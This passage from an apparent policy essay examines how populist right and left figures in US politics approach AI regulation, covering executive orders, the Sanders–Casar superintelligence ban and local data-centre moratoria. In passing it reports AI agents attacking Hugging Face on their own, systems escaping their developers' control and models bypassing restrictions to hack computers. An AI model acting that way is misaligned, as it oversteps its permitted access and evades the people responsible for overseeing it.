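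They also expect AI to make the country richer. In November 2025 Sacks warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) credits AI-related activity with roughly a million new American jobs, more than the number of layoffs employers have attributed to AI. It contrasts this with a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is too early to call Amodei's forecast false, but people who predict mass unemployment do have to explain why it has not yet arrived. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made a moral case for speed in a 2023 manifesto, arguing that if AI is slowed, people will die whom it could have saved.

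Cruz is particularly concerned about conflicting rules, and argues that a patchwork of 50 state regimes could stifle American companies before they can compete globally. He wants federal law to override state AI laws, an idea the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. His SANDBOX Act would also let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules written before the technology existed. His complaint about duplication is reasonable, and many people who want strict rules would also prefer a single national standard. But that complaint concerns who should regulate, and is not a reason to make the national standard weak.

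Conservative critics of Hawley's liability plan argue that AI developers should not be held responsible for crimes committed with their products. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the plan to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use one of its cars to get away. The comparison works for a criminal who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, but it is a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face, in which the AI acted on its own.

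Both sides distrust the AI companies. Townhall doubts executives who warn of catastrophe, because such warnings bring them headlines and influence over policy, and might help them dominate the technology. It concludes that there should be few rules. Hawley wants Congress to write the rules without the companies' help.

### Trump sides with the industry

Trump is the clearest American example of a populist in Weyland's sense, which makes it less puzzling that he sides with an industry many of his followers distrust. In 2016 he told them "I alone can fix it". The Associated Press sees the same philosophy in his approach to AI (*Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*, CityNews, 2026).

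In May 2026 Trump came close to giving Bannon's side a small part of what it wanted. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials then drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

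Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, when executives were already travelling to Washington for it. Sacks, who had left his government post in March, had phoned Trump that day, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. According to Kahn, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The second fear was reasonable, since the Humans First signatories had asked for compulsory vetting a few days earlier.

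Trump signed a milder order on 2 June, less than two weeks after he called off the ceremony (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). In it, he asked for about a month of early access instead of 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The head of the Future of Life Institute called the order an important step but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). Three months later, the framework for these reviews was still not public, and advocacy groups wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

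His administration does intervene when it chooses to. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which tests had found to be almost as capable. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. A government that favours few rules can still exercise a good deal of control. Under such a system, companies cannot know in advance what they must do, and the public cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

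Trump defended this kind of personal control on 14 September, after Amodei and other industry leaders had called for slower development and more oversight. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. In the same post he claimed he already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. In another post that day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, likening it to the investigations into his links with Russia. He used populist language about hidden enemies to defend an industry that other populists accuse of conspiring against the people.

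On 29 September Trump and Johnson met AI executives in private, and the White House announced that the executives had signed a set of safety commitments, the White House Accord. According to Roll Call, the accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. Trump called it "morally binding". Blumenthal replied at Hawley's hearing the next day that the companies could simply decide to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The audits could be useful if companies carry them out and publish the results. But a company that withdraws faces no fine, and the accord gives no one the power to stop a release.

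### Where the populist right helps safety rules, and where it does not

Approval before release is the populist right's strongest contribution to safety rules. Democrats who propose it can cite support from Bannon and a few dozen pastors to show that it is not a left-wing idea. Hawley's vote matters too, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and the Democrats' new majority will need Republicans to reach that number. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) reports Politico's judgement that he could help write bipartisan legislation in 2027 whichever party won the midterms. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican closer to Trump, has been more cautious. He supported the June order but asked the administration to consider the risk of AI that improves itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should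 Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

Cooperation between companies, or between countries, is harder to reconcile with the movement's beliefs. Some AI executives want permission to cooperate on safety, which could require an exemption from antitrust law. Hawley said of such proposals, "No to them colluding any further." His suspicion is reasonable, since firms that agree to slow down together may also agree on prices. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Sam Altman has said the industry needs the government's help with coordination between countries, but neither the Humans First letter's central demand nor Hawley's bill provides for it. The movement puts national sovereignty first, so it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in American laboratories.

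Some of the populist right's proposals would rely on experts, even though populism is associated with distrust of them. Hawley's bill would need a large staff of specialists, and Bannon wants the government to vet models whose dangers only experts can assess. Trump's administration has been more hostile to new regulators. Townhall reports that in August 2026 the administration persuaded the G20 countries, including China and Russia, to endorse the non-binding Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create regulatory bodies specifically for AI.

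Political bias could divert a testing agency from safety. Hawley has long attacked social media companies for allegedly censoring conservatives, and Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" required federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. Neither the letter's central demand nor Hawley's bill includes a test of a model's politics. But the bill does count an erosion of civil liberties as an adverse incident, and an official could stretch that phrase to cover a chatbot's answers about elections or gender. Under the bill, the only result would be an unfavourable report. If the government could refuse approval, it could keep a model off the market because of the political views in its answers, and companies might spend their effort on pleasing the president instead of making the model safe.

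Loyalty to Trump is the biggest obstacle. The Humans First signatories praised his "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" in the same letter that asked him to reverse his policy. Toscano blamed Sacks. When Trump dropped the May order, people again blamed his Silicon Valley allies. This lets his supporters keep pressing him without breaking with him, but it also means he loses little by refusing them. Some on the right may not want restraint at all. James Poulos, writing in The Blaze (2026) after the midterms, thought the right was "even more desperate to control the tech than the left is", a desire that an independent regulator would frustrate.

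Hawley has gone further than most in opposing the president's policy. He held his hearing the day after Trump announced the accord, and called for laws instead of the promises Trump had accepted. Two of the other Republicans at the hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, talked about staying ahead of China.

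## What the populist left wants on AI

Left-wing populists can attack Trump and the AI companies together, which Bannon and Hawley find hard. Their best-known figures in Congress are Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. They argue that AI is giving a few very rich men more wealth and power, and that the public should decide whether and how companies build it. Sanders and Casar have written a bill to ban superintelligence outright, which goes much further than the testing programme in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

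### Wealth, power and the right to decide

In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders called AI and robotics "the most profound technological revolution in world history". In an opinion article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he objected that billionaires were rushing ahead "without democratic input or accountability", and wrote that the industry had spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting.

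Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, draws a similar lesson from the conduct of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In December 2026 she questioned him at a hearing prompted by fears that advanced chips might have reached China. Warren said his actions showed why Congress had to pass laws and not rely on chief executives' assurances, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

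Sanders also wants the public to own part of the industry. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. He estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Those payments would require a return of about 5% a year. One policy analyst called the idea "nutty", and others predicted companies would move abroad.

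The fund fits badly with Sanders's other plans. Its value would depend on investors expecting AI companies to grow, but he also wants to stop those companies from developing more advanced models. A government that owned half of a company would lose money whenever its own regulators blocked a release. But if the shares carried votes, the government could use them to make a company more cautious, which private investors seldom do.

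Unions usually make a narrower demand, that workers should have a say before an employer brings AI into their jobs. The Writers Guild of America won a version of this after its 2023 strike, in a contract that stops studios from forcing writers to use AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have pressed states to require a human operator in self-driving trucks. Neither demand depends on a view about how dangerous AI might become. But the writers' contract binds only the studios that signed it, so it does not restrict the companies that train the models.

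Sanders's own case about jobs is weaker. In a 2025 report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, his staff used ChatGPT to estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A chatbot's estimates of which tasks a machine could do are poor evidence of how many people employers will lay off.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before publishing its text. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

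The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, published by Sanders's Senate office, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as a person, so the first definition might have banned a product that had just gone on sale.

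The later definition is narrower. It covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The ban could therefore apply to a system capable of such harm even if it were worse than people at most mental work.

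A second prohibition applies much sooner. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the others include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ban covers use inside a company as well as release to the public, so it would close the gap that MIRI found in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

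A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce all this, with advice from a board of scientists. Companies would send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and would need its final approval before deploying one. It could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

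A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit assets and intellectual property. Some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could lose the right to work in the industry for ten. The prison terms would cover reckless violations, in which a person knowingly ignores a serious risk, as well as intentional ones. The sponsors compare these sentences to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

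### What would happen to existing models

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the new department's secretary would adjust it every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. People could keep using a chatbot already on the market, but its maker could not improve it. Read literally, the pause would stop the maker from retraining the chatbot to fix a newly discovered weakness.

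The length of the pause would depend on the president. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, but that would prolong the pause on an industry he wanted to help. He could instead quickly fill the posts with industry allies who would write weak rules and end the pause.

The ban on precursor traits could remove existing models. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that AI models could already bypass restrictions to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories are developing now.

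Recent evidence supports Reason's reading. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. The pause would not cover smaller systems, but he and Sanders have not explained how a frontier model that fits their description could remain legal.

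Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. They will lapse when Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers, wants it at the top of the new majority's agenda "on day 1". The bill would need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was, however, using the word as a grander name for AI in general.

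In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. He thought it might win some Republican support. He would need new wording, because the present bill uses the term once and never defines it.

### Whether a ban could work

ITIF (2026), a science and technology policy think tank, objects to the ban because of the benefits people would lose. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, both of which politicians say they want. This is a strong objection to a long pause on all advanced systems, but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence alone, since many medical uses may not require a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. Castro's argument would still apply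 if the most capable systems turned out to be the best at finding new drugs.

Some critics of the AI industry also think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". But Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

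The sponsors' bill only partly addresses AI development in other countries. It would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to keep others from building it. Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. But the pause would apply to American companies without waiting for a treaty.

It may be harder to decide when a company has broken the ban. "Human cognitive performance" covers many domains, and nobody has settled which ones count or how to combine them. The clause about destroying humanity is no easier to apply, because an examiner cannot test a model by letting it try. The ban carries up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

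Defenders of the bill can reply that legislators often leave such details to an agency, and that inspectors can test for the precursor traits it lists. Evaluators already measure whether a model can break into computers or help with research on biological weapons. But present models may already have the traits that evaluators can measure. If the department read the list strictly, it would ban products in daily use. A loose reading would leave the bill dependent on the definition that nobody can yet measure. A better bill would set a tested level for each trait and let the department revise it, as the present bill lets the secretary revise the computing threshold.

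### Prices, wages and bailouts

Casar's Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act would forbid companies to use automated systems to set individual prices or wages based on people's personal data. He has accused Delta Air Lines of pricing this way, but the airline denies using personal data to set prices, according to Straight Arrow News. The bill is part of his "New Affordability Agenda", which he hopes will show voters that progressives have a plan to stop unregulated AI from making their lives worse.

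The bill is much easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, because it forbids a practice that exists and has identifiable victims. But an investigator who saw two customers pay different prices would have to look inside the seller's system to find out why. Enforcing the bill would therefore give a regulator practice in demanding records that companies prefer to keep private, and safety inspectors would need to demand such records too.

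House progressives put forward a resolution in October 2026 against a bailout of AI companies. Its supporters fear that investors will keep the profits if AI succeeds and taxpayers will bear the losses if it fails. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief had suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said the company did not want such guarantees.

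Refusing a bailout could make companies a little more careful with money, because lenders who expect no rescue have more reason to ask how a company will repay them. It would do little to prevent a dangerous release, and might encourage one if a company short of cash rushed a model to market. A resolution also cannot stop a later Congress from voting for a rescue. Sanders's wealth fund would make a rescue more tempting, since every American would have a stake in AI companies' share prices.

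### The dispute over extinction

Sanders and Casar treat extinction as a real possibility, but much of the left has long suspected that AI companies talk about it for their own benefit. Brian Merchant made this case in a March 2023 Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*. On this view, executives who warn that their product might end the world are advertising it to investors and customers as extraordinarily powerful, and they gain a reputation for responsibility as well.

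Researchers in the AI ethics camp add that the warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. That same month Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, published a reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They said that the actions of people and corporations caused the harms, and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Legislators have limited time, and if Congress spends a year defining superintelligence, it may do nothing for workers rejected by faulty software.

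This is a good reason to be wary of executives, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who doesn't sell a chatbot, signed the 2023 letter. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Employees like him may be wrong, but they gain little by calling for a ban on their employer's main project. Breaking into a company is very far from ending humanity, but the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face also made it harder to dismiss the fear of losing control as salesmanship.

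People who take superintelligence seriously argue that its risks should come first. A government can compensate people for an unfair price or a wrongful dismissal, and voters can replace a government that refuses, but neither would be possible if people permanently lost control to a machine. Sceptics can answer that this argument would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent a disaster that no one can show to be likely. That objection has some force against a ban with no end date, but much less against an audit, which costs little if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

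Sanders and Casar have tried to avoid choosing between the two sides. Casar says superintelligence could kill people whether it is "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his Senate office, Sanders cited AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and said that the future must not belong to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". A voter can support the bill for either reason. But if a company ever proved that it could control its system, safety advocates might allow the release, while opponents of oligarchy would still object.

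### Law instead of trust

The left's main contribution to safety rules is insisting that companies be required to follow them. Casar said voluntary commitments are "not how this works in any other industry". In their announcement, he and Sanders said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards proved inadequate, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

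A law could also help executives who say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sanders's Senate office about a separate bill to halt data centre construction, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said something like this. If Congress made every American company slow down, the companies would not need the kind of agreement among themselves that Hawley calls collusion. But both men also had other countries in mind, which Congress cannot bind.

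Whistleblower protection and product liability are natural causes for this movement. Unions have long defended workers who speak out against an employer, and current employees of AI companies have already endorsed the ban. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, and a federal law could extend that protection nationwide. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that Democrats are considering product liability rules, which Hawley also wants. Liability rules appeal both to people who care about present harms and to those who fear worse.

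Distrust of AI companies becomes a problem when regulators need the companies' help. Outside evaluators often depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, and the companies have much of the relevant expertise. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. An inspector with a court order but no cooperation from the engineers might learn very little.

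The ban's heavy penalties could make this worse. A company that found a forbidden trait in a model it tested would know it possessed an illegal system, so its lawyers might advise it not to test. An employee who had worked on the model might stay silent for fear of prison. The sponsors can answer that wilful ignorance would be risky because the department would monitor models at every stage. Another remedy would be to protect companies and staff who promptly report a dangerous result, while punishing those who hide one.

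### Licences and monopolies

For years the left has wanted to break up the largest technology companies, but a licensing system could help them stay large. An established company can more easily pay for lawyers and security staff, and survive a long wait for approval, than a new one can. Altman proposed a federal licensing agency when he testified to the Senate in 2023, and critics suspected him of wanting to keep competitors out. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could favour established companies even before the department issued a licence, because they might go on selling models already on the market while a newcomer could not start selling one it had finished.

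Safety advocates and opponents of monopoly also differ over how many frontier companies there should be. A regulator can watch three laboratories more closely than thirty. More companies might lower prices and reduce each owner's power, but might also give more rivals a reason to test less thoroughly. Breaking OpenAI into several competing laboratories would satisfy the left's opponents of monopoly but could speed up the race that Sanders wants to stop.

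Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that the computing threshold would spare small developers who train modest systems, and that the government already both licenses banks and reviews their mergers. Congress could also separate the companies that build frontier models from those that own the chips and data centres, which would reduce their power without creating new laboratories. However, Sanders and Casar's summaries of the bill contain no such measure. As they describe it, the bill would let the new department close a company that broke the rules, but would not limit the size of one that followed them.

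## Whether data-centre bans make AI safer

Left-wing and right-wing populists agree more about data centres than about anything else in AI policy. The committee Conserve Ohio helped to put bans on large data centres before voters in ten Ohio towns. A Republican, Nick Owens, and a left-leaning independent, Austin Baurichter, founded the committee (Clark, 2026, *Data Centers Are on the Ballot*). A data-centre ban governs buildings rather than the models that companies train in them, so it is not a safety rule, but some supporters expect it to make AI safer by slowing the industry down. Whether it does depends largely on who imposes the ban and what would end it.

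### The federal moratorium bill

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026, more than five months before the bill to ban superintelligence. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones. It covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have liquid cooling or the dense power supply that AI chips need. A large centre for ordinary cloud computing could therefore fall under the moratorium even if it trained no AI models.

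Building could resume only after Congress had passed laws on three subjects. The laws would have to make the government review and approve AI products before their release, which is close to what Steve Bannon and his allies asked of Trump in their May letter. They would also have to include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the industry's wealth with the public. Finally, they would have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or taking subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let the affected communities refuse them. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

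Of the conditions for lifting the moratorium, only the requirement for approval is a safety rule. If Congress made companies submit every frontier model for testing but did nothing about jobs, the halt would continue. Safety advocates who would accept new data centres in return for compulsory testing might find the conditions too strict. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

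Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Sanders's summary had said that AI products might threaten "the future of humanity". The matching passage in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability", although she still spoke of the "existential harm" that AI poses. The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January.

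### Maine and Texas

In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. This would have been the first statewide freeze, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill. Its supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

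Governor Janet Mills said she would have signed the moratorium bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed mill in the town of Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The mill had accounted for about 22% of the town's tax base, and she expected the data centre to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She wanted a moratorium elsewhere because of the environment and electricity rates, so it made sense to exempt a project that would reuse the mill's buildings, water and electrical equipment. That reasoning would not justify an exemption from a policy meant to slow the training of dangerous models, because reusing a mill does not make the models trained there safer.

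Texas, under the Republican governor Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Such a pause withholds grid electricity, so a developer who can generate power on site may still be able to build. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship in November, has called for an immediate moratorium until the state has more thorough regulation, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

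### The November ballot measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The Straits Times counts at least 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts 47. All three report that the industry won only in Harwood, a North Dakota town of roughly 800 people.

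Counts of Ohio's data-centre ballot measures range from 18 to 21. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists every result, which explains most of the difference. Eighteen communities voted on 21 questions, because Wilmington voted separately on rezoning four pieces of land. The total of 20 in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* matches neither count. Voters in Piqua and Urbana also recalled four local officials, and counting those recalls as data-centre measures would bring the total to 25. WVXU published the results before the counties had certified them, but few were close. The narrowest was 53%, in Sprigg Township.

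Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) goes too far in claiming that every measure outside Harwood banned construction or halted planned projects. Only 11 of the 21 Ohio questions were bans, and eight of those exempted smaller centres, usually those drawing up to 25 megawatts. Grove City now requires a citywide vote on large developments. The village of Perry set noise rules and will make developers who want tax incentives post a bond to back their promises of jobs and revenue. Monroeville's question was only advisory. A resident who wants a data centre on better terms could support several of these measures.

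### From a blocked building to a safer model

A moratorium could reduce severe risks by giving legislators more time to write rules before the most dangerous models exist. If companies cannot find sites, they get new computing capacity later and train frontier models more slowly. Sanders's Senate office describes the federal bill's purpose as giving "democracy a chance to catch up".

Local bans may not prevent much construction. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and WVXU expects those with permits to go ahead largely as planned. State law often protects approvals that a developer already holds. A developer without a permit can go to the next town, and a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool* argues that AI companies would pay more for land. A company may not have to move its project at all. In Harwood, where construction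 had already begun, a councilman feared that new restrictions would lead the developer, Applied Digital, to detach its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue.

Companies could not buy an exemption from a national moratorium, but they could build abroad. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation that opposes a national ban, points to Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia, though it has no evidence that American votes caused the expansion. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez anticipated the problem, and their bill would forbid exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify, so the rule would cut off American allies as well as rivals and give all of them a reason to develop their own chips.

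A moratorium would stop additions to computing capacity but leave existing data centres running, so AI training would not have to fall immediately. Companies use much of their existing capacity to answer customers' requests. A company short of chips could raise prices or ration use to free chips for training, or look for ways to train better models on the same hardware. The federal bill would be harder to evade than a local construction ban because it also covers upgrades, which would probably include replacing old chips with faster ones in an existing building.

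Estimates of the resulting delay are rough. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a full year without construction might delay frontier AI by only a matter of months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a formula for slower growth in computing. It measures ability by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability, such as 50%:

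future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If computing capacity grew at half its earlier rate, the time horizon would take twice as long to double. The delay is longest for abilities that are furthest away, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. A moratorium would therefore have little effect on models released next year and more on those several years off, provided it lasted. The forecast relies on data from OpenAI alone and assumes that the past relationship between computing and ability will hold. If AI systems become good at improving AI software, progress may depend less on new data centres.

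Legislators would still have to use the extra time. If they did not, the end of a moratorium could be dangerous, because companies would have spent the halt improving their methods and could then apply them to a lot of new hardware at once. The federal bill at least keeps the halt in force until Congress acts. Local bans have no such condition, and politicians have so far responded to the anger behind them with measures about electricity. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill encouraging state regulators to protect other customers from the costs of large power users. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance another bill with protections for ratepayers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An industry group, Infrastructure for America, responded to the November results with a voluntary pledge on transparency,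 community investment, and local power and water. These are reasonable responses to residents' complaints, but a company could satisfy all of them without testing its models.

### A county ban compared with a training threshold

Suppose a county bans data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts, the most common limit in the November measures. Its state has a law like California's SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. An AI company and a photo-storage firm that trains no models each want to build a 200-megawatt centre in the county.

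The ban stops both of them. The AI company looks for another county and tests its next model just as it would have before. Or it might stay and build a centre just small enough to be legal, which could still train a model that the state law covers. The Nvidia chips that companies used in 2023 and 2024 each perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and need roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A 25-megawatt centre can power about 18,000 of them, which together perform about 7 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 160 days. A company that wanted to train a much larger model, or to train this one within weeks, would need a bigger site or several sites working together.

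The state law applies to the AI company because of how much computing went into its model, wherever the chips are, but it does not cover the photograph firm. The AI company must publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. It may still build its 200-megawatt centre, raise its neighbours' bills, train at any speed and release a model that did badly in a test. Neither rule would affect a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in a small building.

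### The wrong target, or the only lever

The LessWrong post argues that the federal moratorium would be counterproductive. It describes the complaints about data centres' water and energy use as mostly unfounded, and warns that Sanders's bill could tie them to AI safety. The tech right could then dismiss every later proposal as left-wing environmentalism "dressed up in safety language". The post recommends instead that advocates persuade legislators of both parties that frontier AI could help to create biological weapons, and work towards a treaty against superintelligence with international monitoring of data centres.

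Opposition to data centres has since proved much less partisan than the author feared. Mother Jones reports that even most Republicans oppose new ones in their communities. But the post was about a bill from Sanders, and the House version had no original Republican cosponsors. A legislator can favour a local ban and reject the national one. The Cato Institute comes close to this position when it says that communities should make these decisions, "including when they reject them".

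Objections also come from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut and argues that it will not produce democratic oversight of how AI develops. Baurichter's aims suggest why it might not. He told WVXU that he never wanted another shovelful of dirt moved for a data centre anywhere in the world, and that he would give up some of his internet connection so that he could drink water. He could achieve those aims without a rule about AI models. NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so the result does not show how many wanted a rule about models.

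Defenders of the moratoria reply that people should use the power they have. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, another LessWrong post, argues that a moratorium is not good policy but that parts of one would be tolerable if it strengthened the opposition to AI and gave safety advocates a stake in that opposition. Local campaigns are easy to start. Michael Swartz's group in Harwood needed 40 signatures to put its measure on the ballot and collected 91 in three days. In Piqua, voters removed three commissioners after the city approved a data centre for Meta. Voters have no comparable way to remove a Meta director or to demand that the company test a model.

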